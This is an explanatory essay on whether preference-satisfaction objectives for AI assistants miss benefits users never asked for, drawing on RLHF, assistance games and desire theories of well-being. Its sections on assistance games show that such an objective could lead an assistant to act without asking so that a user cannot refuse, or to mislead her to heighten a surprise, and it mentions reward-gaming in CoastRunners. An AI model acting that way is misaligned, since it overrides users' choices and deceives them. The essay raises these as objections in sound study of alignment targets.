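# Do preference-satisfaction objectives miss the unrequested benefits an AI assistant could give its users?

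## Requests, preferences and benefits

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks such as booking or buying. The companies that build assistants train them partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and judge the result largely by whether users got what they asked for and liked it. A preference-satisfaction objective is the goal of satisfying the preferences of a system's user or users. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such an objective leaves out unrequested benefits, which are things that are good for the user but that the user did not ask the assistant for. The question is practical because dots, the assistants whose wider release OpenAI announces in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, already look for ways to help before the user asks.

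Suppose Marta rents a flat in a country whose language she reads badly. Her landlord sends her a letter about last year's heating costs, and at two in the morning she photographs both sides and asks an AI assistant to translate it. The assistant translates the letter, then does four things she did not ask for.

The assistant points out that the small print on the back gives tenants until Friday to claim a refund. Marta wants her money back, and she would have asked about a deadline if she had thought there might be one. This is a latent preference, a want that a person has but has not expressed.

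The landlord has ended his letter with two lines of verse. The assistant names the poet and adds one short poem in translation. Marta has not read a poem since school and has no wish to, but she reads this one, looks for another the following week, and within a year owns everything the poet wrote. Her preference for this poetry was unformed that night. She would form it only by reading some, so the assistant could not have discovered it by asking what she wanted, however well it phrased the question.

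This is also the third night running that Marta has written after two o'clock, and the assistant urges her to sleep more. Suppose more sleep would do her good, but she never comes to want it. Then she could benefit from something for which she has no preference. Such a case is harder to construct than it looks, because most people who resist advice about sleep would still like to be less tired. If Marta is one of them, the advice serves a want she has by a means she dislikes. For the benefit to serve none of her preferences, she would have to understand the tradeoff and still prefer the late nights, and some philosophers will then doubt that more sleep would be good for her at all.

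Finally, the assistant has turned the landlord's stern paragraph about the bins into a limerick, and Marta laughs out loud. A pleasant surprise is any unrequested benefit that the user did not expect and is glad to receive, so the refund may qualify too. But the refund would be worth just as much if she had expected it, whereas the limerick would be worth less. Asking first whether she wanted a limerick would therefore have spoiled some of the fun.

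Researchers can partly measure this sort of surprise. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a questionnaire about users' experience of serendipity on a platform, has separate items for finding something they weren't searching for, something unexpected, and something that would have been harder to find without the platform. Marta's refund deadline would score high on the first item and perhaps low on the second, while the limerick would score high on both. These scores don't show how much of her pleasure came from the surprise. To measure that, researchers would have to compare reactions to the same limerick when it is announced and when it is not.

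### What an assistant could aim at

Whether the assistant has done well depends on what its job is. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things that designers could align an AI system with, and Marta's four extras fall under different ones.

The narrowest target is following the user's instructions, which leaves out any benefit the user didn't request. Gabriel objects that this target is too literal. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and it did. An artificial agent that had learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

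Under expressed intentions, the system does what the user means. Marta presumably wants a translation to find out what the letter requires of her, so the deadline arguably falls within her intention, but the poem does not. Gabriel thinks closing the gap between instruction and intention may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Even then, an intention can rest on a mistake or aim at harm.

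Revealed preferences are what a person's choices suggest they want. If Marta has chased refunds before, her revealed preferences cover the deadline. Nothing she has done suggests an interest in the poet, and her choice to stay up night after night wrongly suggests that she doesn't want more sleep. Gabriel raises several difficulties with using revealed preferences as the target. Many different reward functions (rules that give each outcome a number) fit the same behaviour equally well, and choices are reliable evidence only about situations that people actually face. People also choose things that harm them, and they adapt their wants to what they have had, so someone who grew up without poetry is unlikely to miss it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, for much the same reasons: a person may click on a link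 without gaining anything from it or valuing what it leads to.

Informed preferences are what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts; Gabriel adds that these preferences must also be rational. The deadline easily meets this definition. The poet is a harder case, because it is unclear what being informed about a poet means. Marta could learn that he wrote sonnets and that critics admire him, and remain indifferent. If being informed includes having read him for a year, then the informed Marta does want the poem, but she has become a different reader. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, allow for both descriptions. Sometimes people learn what they wanted all along, and then a system can aim at the underlying preference. In other cases people change what they value, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better, and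 the later preference is in no sense better informed than the earlier one. Even a perfectly informed Marta might still stay up instead of sleeping, since Gabriel follows Hume in holding that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including self-harming ones.

The advice about sleep clearly fits only under interest or well-being, where the system does what is objectively best for the user. Gabriel mentions goods such as health, education, social relationships and autonomy. The poet fits too, if loving literature makes a life better. But because autonomy is on the same list as health, an assistant that nags Marta to go to bed every night may improve her health while reducing her autonomy. Gabriel also thinks that interests alone cannot settle what an assistant should do. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that does not entitle them to steal or an assistant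 to help.

The last target is values, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Whether the system should provide any of the four extras depends on those values. For example, a society that prizes privacy might object to an assistant that counts Marta's late nights. Gabriel favours this target because principles can let the user direct the system while limiting what it may do, though he grants that this leaves open which principles to choose and who has the right to choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice.

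The limerick differs from the other cases because the problem lies less in the target than in the method. A general liking for jokes would bring it under several of these headings, but any procedure that checks with Marta beforehand would spoil the joke. In the list, Gabriel sorts targets by what they track and says little about when a preference has to exist in order to count, which is the question the poet example depends on.

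### How assistants learn from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to Marta, so developers learn one from examples. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. Developers start with a language model they have already taught to answer questions. They collect people's comparisons of its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Then they adjust the first model until its answers score well on the reward model.

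In the comparison step, a rater sees a request with two or more answers and marks the better one. Say that answer A is a translation of the letter with a note about the deadline, answer B is the translation alone, and the rater picks A. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r, and turns the two numbers into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

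The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that A is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model. To fit it, developers adjust the reward model so that the penalty −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is small on average across all the comparisons. If A was the chosen response, the penalty is about 0.13 when the model scores A two points above B, and about 2.13 when it scores A two points below.

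The assistant then answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, and optimizing for it too strongly produces strange results, developers also limit how far training can move the assistant from its initial behavior.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every r leaves each prediction the same, so r is not an amount of benefit, which is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy. Most information about the strength of a preference is lost before the formula is applied. Raters often mark how much better an answer is on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly keep only which answer won. According to Lambert, Meta used the size of the gap in training its Llama 2 models,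 then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Without it, a note that saves Marta a month's rent and a slightly smoother sentence can each count as one win, and the difference between them shows up only in how reliably raters choose each one.

Raters judge an answer only against the alternatives they are shown. If they compare two translations and neither comes with a poem, the comparison gives the reward model no direct evidence about whether adding a poem would improve the answer.

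Developers train current assistants on comparisons, example answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. They also use language models to supply some of the comparisons that people once made. If an assistant mentions deadlines unasked, the habit may therefore not have come from human raters.

### Request, rating and preference

People often use "preference" for three different things. Marta's request is the sentence she typed. A rating is someone's judgment that one answer is better than another. Her preference is her ranking of possible outcomes, including ones she has not mentioned, such as getting the refund.

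Someone other than Marta usually gives the rating. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the comparisons behind the most popular models, although companies also collect thumbs up or down, and choices between two answers, from people using their products. Professional raters follow written instructions, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that time pressure, cultural context and ambiguity also shape their verdicts, and that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters answer questions like "How well do these responses follow the provided instructions?", which are about whether an answer is good of its kind, not whether it is good for the user as a whole. A rater could enjoy the limerick and still be correct to mark it down because it isn't part of a translation. When Marta does the rating herself,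 her thumbs up at five past two records what she thinks at that moment, a year before she can know what the poet will mean to her.

Her behaviour doesn't simply reveal her preferences either. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes the long-known gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. It also cites a pair of decision experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow. For some questions, people may have no settled ranking of the options.

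Distinguishing requests, preferences and benefits helps show whether a failure counts against preference satisfaction as an objective. If the assistant leaves out the refund deadline because raters dislike long answers, it has failed to satisfy Marta's preferences, and the remedy is better ratings. The advice about sleep raises a different problem, which would remain even if the assistant knew everything Marta wants, unless one accepts a desire theory of well-being, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want.

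### Where the views divide

Defenders of preference-satisfaction objectives hold that preferences, properly understood, already cover unrequested help, because an assistant that is unsure what Marta wants has reason to look beyond what she typed. Others think this works only on some theories of desire, because it is doubtful that the poem can satisfy a want she forms on reading it. Critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think assistants should aim at something other than preferences, whether her well-being or the standards of a good assistant. Advocates of restraint think the assistant should keep to the translation, and they can point to the psychological research in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), which finds that unsolicited help can feel intrusive and threatening even when it is useful.

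Some of these questions are philosophical and no experiment will settle them, but many are factual. One is whether people can tell in advance what will benefit them. If they are poor at this, asking Marta first protects her less than it seems to. Another is whether raters reward or penalize unrequested help, which determines how far the current training method is responsible for any missing benefits. A third is whether users end up better off when assistants help them unasked.

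## The view that preferences already cover unrequested help

Defenders of preference satisfaction treat Marta's request, the time of day, the letter and her earlier requests as evidence of what she wants. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences without fully knowing them should translate the letter and also mention the refund deadline, because she would probably want both.

### The assistance game

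The standard formal version of this idea comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They define a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human and a robot. It has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
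- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this human cares about. She knows θ and the robot does not.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the payoff in state s when the two take those actions. Both players receive the same number.
- P₀, the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know, and γ, a discount between 0 and 1 on later payoffs.

In every round both players see the state, choose an action, and see what the other did. Both try to maximise the expected value of the sum of γ^t · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) over all rounds t. Because they share this payoff, the robot works for the human. For example, the robot is rewarded when a person gets her morning coffee, whereas a robot that copied her reward function would try to get itself a coffee every morning.

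In Marta's case, the state includes the letter and the approaching Friday. Her action is to type a request, and the assistant's possible actions include translating, adding a note, asking a question and saying nothing more. Her request is evidence about θ because people with different values of θ tend to type different things.

People also choose what to type with the reader in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips, and working alone she would make two of them, worth 1.04. But if the robot initially treated all values of θ as equally likely, two paperclips would show only that θ is above 0.5. The robot would estimate θ at 0.75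 and make ninety paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes fifty of each, worth 50. Marta may similarly keep her request short because she expects a sensible assistant to work out the rest.

This works only if both sides read the hints in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best the pair could do if they had agreed on their strategies beforehand, and note that a real system would also have to cope with partners who have made no such agreement. Computation also limits how well the pair can do. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a version in which the pair play many rounds and learn as they go. Their algorithms guarantee that the pair will eventually earn about 63% of what the best joint strategy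 would have earned, and they prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

A simpler design would learn what Marta wants first and act on it afterwards. DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah and his colleagues argued against that design in the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, and Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL with an example. Alice is at the office and her robot has to bake her a pie, but it doesn't know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks which she wants, and adds the filling. A system that must finish learning before it starts to act can't form this plan, because the robot asks Alice after it has already started the pie.

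Such a system is also bad at choosing questions. Shah imagined a household robot that asks when Alice likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, then where she would hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer would reveal something about her reward function, but a robot that was planning its own actions could see that the last one was unlikely to matter. It could also learn while it worked. If it saw Alice collecting ingredients for a pie while it was loading the dishwasher, it could fetch the mixing bowl without being asked.

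Shah said that the argument concerns ideal agents and leaves aside how to build one. He also described on TalkRL how a robot might learn people's preferences without seeing anyone act. If it finds fragile vases unbroken on tables, it can infer that somebody prefers them whole.

### Acting, asking or waiting

An assistant in this game also has reasons to hold back. Suppose Marta's assistant could send her refund claim to the landlord itself. This is worth 10 to her if she welcomes it. It costs her 15 if she doesn't, perhaps because she is about to ask him for a new boiler and would rather not start with a demand for money. Asking her first costs 1, for the interruption, and for now assume that her answer is always right. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the chance that she would welcome the help, then:

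- acting yields 10p − 15(1 − p), or 25p − 15;
- asking yields 10p − 1, since the assistant goes ahead only if she says yes;
- waiting yields 0.

| Chance she would welcome it | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −13.75 | −0.5 | 0 | Wait |
| 70% | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | Ask |
| 97% | 9.25 | 8.7 | 0 | Act |

Asking becomes better than waiting when p passes 10%, and acting becomes better than asking when p passes about 93%. The second threshold is high because a mistake would do a lot of harm. Adding a line about the deadline at the foot of the translation would do less harm if unwanted, perhaps −1 to Marta. Acting then yields 11p − 1, which is always at least as good as asking, so there is no need to ask Marta first whether she would like to hear about the deadline.

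Marta's history changes p. If p starts at 70%, the odds are 7 to 3. Marta disputed a water bill in the spring. If people who would welcome the claim are three times as likely to have done this as people who would not, the odds rise to 7 to 1, or 87.5%, and the assistant should still ask. In May she thanked the assistant for sending a similar claim. If that is four times as likely among people who would welcome this one, and the two clues are independent, the odds rise to 28 to 1, or about 97%, and the assistant should send the claim.

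The approach appeals to defenders mainly because a single objective determines when the assistant should help Marta unasked, when it should check with her first and when it should leave her alone, without a separate rule about initiative. Advocates of restraint will object that an assistant doesn't have permission to act just because the user is very likely to thank it. A defender can count overstepping as a harm to be weighed against the benefits, but then has to say how large that harm is.

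### A test in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A person has a particular house to build, out of more than 10^400 possible houses, and the assistant can't see the plan. Both players gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

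A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly. Early in training, the assistant didn't know the plan, so it got most blocks wrong and lost points for building, and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict, from what has happened so far, which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, it uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves and choose a good one.

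The researchers first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated builder. The builder took 245 actions working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human expert helper, built about 3% and saved the builder only four actions.

In the next test, real people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with a human expert. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player outlined a foundation, AssistanceZero dug it out. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

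This is good evidence that an assistant can find and satisfy latent preferences without a request. It is weaker evidence against current training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues found full reinforcement learning from human feedback hard to apply to the game, so they compared their assistant only with the one trained to imitate. The participants also had a specific house to build, so none of them had to work out what they wanted.

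Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might apply to language models. The messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would serve as θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. If the task were a program that had to pass tests the user couldn't see, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user had missed. This would reward help like the refund note, but Marta's limerick would earn no reward unless the task description included it.

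Most developers train their assistants another way. Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that by 2022 the default had become training against a reward model, with no human acting alongside the system and no allowance for people's uncertainty about what they want. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models. So assistance games are a better guide to what a preference-satisfaction objective could be than to how today's assistants learn.

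### When she would say no and be glad later

The calculation for the refund claim assumed that Marta's answer would be right. Suppose the poem has the same payoffs, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. There is a 70% chance that she would be glad of the poem, but if the assistant asks, she will say no whether or not she would be glad of it, because she doesn't want to read poetry. Asking now yields −1, since the assistant interrupts her and learns nothing, while acting still yields 2.5.

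Most people's answers will be somewhere between infallible and useless. Suppose Marta always refuses things she would not be glad of, and says yes to things she would be glad of with probability a. Asking then yields 10pa − 1. At p = 70% this is 7a − 1, which is better than acting without asking only when a is above one half. So at these stakes the assistant should ask only if Marta can recognise more than half of the things she would be glad of.

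A defender of the objective will say that it still covers the poem. θ assigns values to whole outcomes, including the one in which Marta reads the poem and loves it, and the value of that outcome doesn't depend on whether she expected the poem. This is plausible if a desire she forms when she reads the poem counts as one of her preferences, as it does on theories that count desires held at the moment of enjoyment.

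But the same reasoning gives the assistant a motive to ignore Marta's refusal. If her refusal carries no information, sending the poem after she declines is still worth 2.5, and respecting her answer is worth 0. The defender can reply that Marta also has preferences about how the assistant treats her, and that the harm of being overruled would outweigh the 2.5. The assistant should then respect a refusal if it gets one, but its best plan is to send the poem without asking, so that she can't refuse. Anyone who thinks that asking shows respect will find this a perverse reason not to ask. The defender can only add another penalty for going behind her back, and by then most of the moral judgments are in the penalties.

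*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) studies a game in which the robot knows all the payoffs, while the human starts with beliefs about them that may be wrong and learns more as the two play. Such a robot has good reason to act first and let the human learn the payoffs from experience. Marta's assistant has less to go on. It may know that many people who read one poem by this poet read more, but it doesn't know that Marta will.

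### People who are still learning what they like

The assistance game assumes that Marta knows θ perfectly, and the poem shows how much depends on that assumption. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the original method for solving the game is optimal only if the human always picks the best action. Chan found the assumption of self-knowledge very odd. He gave the example that it is hard to predict whether you will like durian without trying some.

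Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped the assumption. Their model builds on a classic problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, each with its own unknown average payout. In each round the person names an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the person sees which arm it pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the payout and has to guess from her later choices how much she liked it. They measure success by regret, which is how much less the pair earns than it would have by pulling the best arm every time.

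They prove that a robot can help such a person under the fairly weak condition that the arm she asks for most often is the one that has given her the highest average reward so far. The robot tries every arm on a schedule, less and less often as time passes, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. In the long run, the pair's average regret falls to zero. The robot sometimes gives her things she didn't ask for so that she can find out whether she likes them.

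They also prove that a robot can do lasting harm by assuming that a person already knows what she likes. Suppose the robot always pulls the arm she requests most often. If a good arm gives a poor result the first time, she stops asking for it, the robot stops pulling it, and neither discovers the mistake. Similarly, Marta might have read one dull poem at school and never asked for another. An assistant that takes this as a settled dislike of poetry won't suggest any, which makes her less likely to find out whether she would enjoy other poems.

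Chan and colleagues ran simulations with four arms and fifty rounds. One simulated person chose the best arm so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. A robot trained to help this kind of learner added 2.13 to the total reward, while a robot that assumed the person already knew the best arm reduced it by 3.95. In four of the five ways of learning they tested, the robot with the wrong assumption was worse than no robot at all.

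In another version, the robot decided each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person choose. The trained robot began by trying all the arms evenly, then watched what the person picked and settled on the best arm. It explored this way only if the researchers had trained it with people who were still learning.

Some people were also much easier to help than others. One strategy is to stay with an arm after a win and switch after a loss. It is a poor way to gamble, but it lets the robot infer exactly whether the last pull won or lost. With help, people who played this way had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. By analogy, Marta's assistant may learn more from a user who says at once that a poem was boring than from one who politely reserves judgment.

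This is a strong reply to the worry about self-knowledge. The assistant's objective is still to maximise the person's own reward, but it now recommends unrequested things because she can't judge them in advance. The simulated people are very simple, though. Each arm's average reward is fixed from the start, so a person can only discover tastes she already had. Marta may have discovered her love of the poet in this way, or a year of reading may have produced it, and the model can't represent the second possibility. In his later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still calls the idea behind the work good and identifies the harm from ignoring learning as the main result. But he worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and says that the work would be much stronger with data from real people.

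People may also avoid unfamiliar things because they dislike risk. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the model to such people and makes the rewards observable. At least in the paper's brief evaluation, a robot that knows about the risk aversion can correct for it and raise the team's total reward. But the model treats caution as a bias. If Marta simply prefers an evening without gambles, a robot that corrects for her caution acts against her preference.

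### Options she has never heard of

Marta can be unsure how much she would like durian only because she has heard of it. Suppose the local tenants' association files heating claims for its members, and it has never occurred to her that such a service might exist. She has no attitude to the service, not even uncertainty, so her requests and choices can't reveal one. The assistance game assumes that θ already fixes a payoff for every state and every pair of actions, including those she has never thought of.

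A natural reply is that the assistant can tell the user about an option she didn't know she had. This needn't change how she ranks the options she already knew. If she preferred email to post, she can still prefer it. But her old ranking doesn't show where the new option belongs, and before she has ranked it, the assistant has to decide whether to mention it.

Defenders can do better by describing options in terms of their features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this in one algorithm, which assumes the payoff is a weighted sum of features of the state. Suppose Marta cares about money, time and embarrassment, and the assistant has learned from her past choices how much weight she gives each. The association's service saves money, takes ten minutes and spares her a conversation with the landlord. The assistant can add up these weighted features and conclude that she would probably want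 to know about the service, although she has never heard of it.

AssistanceZero succeeds in a similar way. It helped people build houses it had never seen in training, but every house was made from the same ten types of block, counting air as one. It predicts which of the ten belongs in each position and cannot predict any other type.

So a preference-satisfaction objective can cover new combinations of things a person already cares about. Covering a new kind of benefit is harder. If no poem has ever moved Marta, her past choices don't show how much weight she would give to being moved by one. The assistant could estimate that weight from other people, who may not be like her, or it could try a poem on her and see, as the robot does with the arms. In either case, someone must already have put poems on the list of things to try.

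### Surprise as part of the outcome

The limerick raises a problem even if the assistant knows everything about Marta's taste in jokes. If the state records only the contents of the reply, a translation with or without a limerick, then a limerick she expects and one she doesn't are the same outcome and must have the same value, which is false. Giving announced limericks a lower value isn't enough, because after five unannounced limericks in a week she will expect a sixth.

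The obvious repair is to include her expectations in the state, and nothing in the definition of the game forbids it. Let b be the probability that Marta gives, just before she reads the reply, to finding a limerick in it. Suppose a fully expected limerick is worth 1 to her and surprise can add up to 4:

value = 1 + 4(1 − b)

If a limerick has never occurred to her, b is near 0 and she gets about 5. If the assistant asks first and she says yes, b is 1 and she gets 1, minus 1 for being asked, for a total of 0. An assistant with this objective would therefore avoid asking without being told to.

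The assistant would also avoid adding a limerick to every reply. Suppose it adds limericks to a fraction f of its replies, at random, and Marta comes to expect them at that rate. The average value per reply is f(1 + 4(1 − f)), or 5f − 4f². This is 1 if every reply has a limerick, and it peaks at about 1.56 when five replies in eight have one. The numbers are invented, and many tenants would consider five in eight a lot, but any pleasure that fades as people come to expect it will provide the most value at some frequency short of every time.

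The repair requires the assistant to estimate what Marta believes as well as what she likes, because nobody can observe b directly. Chan found a similar difficulty with people who are learning their own tastes. The robot needed a probability distribution over the human's probability distribution, which was far harder to handle than uncertainty about a few fixed parameters.

The other problem is that an assistant can raise the value of a surprise by lowering expectations. If Marta enjoys good news more when she isn't expecting it, the assistant could tell her that a refund is unlikely and then announce that she qualifies. A defender will answer that Marta doesn't want an assistant that misleads her, and that this preference belongs in θ too. That seems right, but it means the objective gives good results only if it includes her preferences about her own beliefs. AssistanceZero's score, for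 example, leaves such preferences out because it counts only blocks.

### Reading values from choices

All these replies assume that the assistant can work out what Marta cares about from what she does. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether language models infer the value behind a choice or something more superficial. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user in which a value and a style always went together. For example, the user might always choose an AI agent that avoids harm and addresses people formally over one that corrects past errors and addresses them informally. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked the model to predict whether the user would choose the informal agent that avoids harm or the formal one that corrects errors.

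The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so guessing would give 0.50. Nine models averaged 0.30, and every one scored below chance. Showing them more choices made almost no difference, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. When the researchers told the models outright to go by the deeper value, the average rose to 0.33. When they had the models reason step by step, it fell to 0.25, apparently because the reasoning kept returning to the style. If Marta had always picked short answers that protected her money, models like these would tend to guess that she wanted short answers, and might leave out the refund to keep the reply brief.

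The result is less damning than it looks, because the user's choices fit value and style equally well, so a model that goes by style has not made a logical error. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. When they checked their materials with people, those people correctly matched the options to their values and styles 98% of the time. But they knew which values were in play, so there is no human score on the task that the models faced. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Still, the benchmark shows that a model can predict someone's choices well for a while without having found the reason for them.

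In the benchmark, one more choice with the styles swapped would separate the two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can remove a deeper ambiguity. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

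Suppose Marta is awake at two in the morning again. She may like late nights and be good at getting what she likes, she may want to sleep but be bad at going to bed, or she may have no preference and stay up out of habit. Combined with a suitable model of how she turns preferences into actions, each explanation can predict everything she would do in any situation. An assistant could therefore forecast her behaviour perfectly and still not know whether to urge her to go to bed.

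Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes both. Some of the simplest pairs are useless, such as one in which a person wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. Every sensible account of Marta also has an opposite of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse of everything and reliably fails to get it. To rule out these accounts, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't come from observation alone.

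People evidently make such assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. A defender of preference satisfaction can add that language models may pick up these shared assumptions, because they learn from enormous amounts of text in which people explain one another's behaviour. That would help with the account in which Marta wants the reverse of everything, since nobody believes it, but less with her late nights, about which sensible people disagree.

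In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) present this disagreement as a meeting at an imaginary technology company, where executives argue about whether to give people cat videos or poetry. One would go by what users spend their time on, and check this by occasionally asking whether they are doing what they most want to do. Another would minimise what users later regret. A third would consult experts or similar users with more life experience. Each has a reasonable objection to the others' proposals. For Marta, the first measure might favour the late nights, the second more sleep and the third the poet. A defender could call any of these results her preference. The assistant could ask Marta which measure she would like it to use, but it would have to interpret her answer just as it interprets the rest of her behaviour.

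## Whether a benefit nobody wanted beforehand can count as a satisfied desire

Marta did not want to read poetry until she had read some, and she had no reason to hope for the limerick that made her laugh. A defender of preference satisfaction can still claim both benefits if the correct theory of well-being counts desires that people form only when they get the thing they desire.

According to the desire theory of well-being, getting what one wants makes a life go well. A desire is satisfied when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Most versions of the theory count only what people want for its own sake. Marta wants the refund for what the money will buy, so on these versions the refund benefits her only through what she does with it later.

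Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, says the theory is appealing partly because it is hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. Pleasant surprises are awkward for the theory because they interest a person only once she has them.

### The objection from pleasant surprises

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, remarked that many pleasures, especially those of sight, hearing and smell, came to him with no noticeable connection to an earlier desire. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2007) quotes this remark along with an example from David Perry, who might enjoy the scent of flowers as he passes a garden without sniffing, slowing down or wishing to.

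Wayne Sumner, in a 1996 book that Heathwood also quotes, gives a reason to think that such pleasures cannot be satisfied desires. He holds that a person can desire only what is still to come. We enjoy what we already have, and we want what we have not yet got. Applied to the limerick, the objection runs:

1. Something is good in itself for Marta only if it satisfies one of her desires.
2. It can satisfy a desire of hers only if she had the desire before she got the thing.
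3. Marta had no desire for the limerick before she read it.
4. So the limerick was not good in itself for her.

The conclusion looks false, since she laughed out loud and was glad of it. So anyone who accepts the claims about timing in steps 2 and 3 has to give up step 1, the desire theory.

Marta, like most people, may have a general wish to be amused on most evenings, but that isn't enough to reject step 3, because she may not have the wish when she reads the limerick. Suppose it is two in the morning, and she is tired and cross and wants only to finish the letter. The limerick could still make her laugh, and the laughter would be just as good for her. A defender could reply that she always wants whatever will turn out to please her. The theory would then cover every pleasant surprise, but it would be using pleasure, not desire, to identify what is good for her.

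### A desire that arrives with its object

Heathwood denies step 2 instead. His earlier paper *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) describes how his wife began to massage his shoulders while he was writing it. He had not been thinking about a massage, but as soon as he felt it, he wanted to be feeling it. If she had asked "Shall I keep it up?" he would have said yes at once. On his view, this was a satisfied desire like any other, except that the desire and the massage began together.

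Heathwood needs to show that the man being massaged desires the present experience, and a yes when asked whether he wants the massage to continue is only indirect evidence of that. Sumner can agree that the man wants it to continue, because the rest of the massage is still to come. The question also fails as a test for short pleasures. Marta may be delighted with one limerick and not want another, and Heathwood accepts the point of Perry's garden, that people can enjoy things without wanting them prolonged.

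Heathwood also describes the reverse case. He had loved a sugary breakfast cereal as a child and wanted to taste it again, but when he did, it was far too sweet and he wanted to spit it out. If a desire were satisfied whenever the person eventually got what they had wanted, this one would have been satisfied. Heathwood argues that he stopped wanting the taste the moment he got it, so he never wanted it and had it at the same time.

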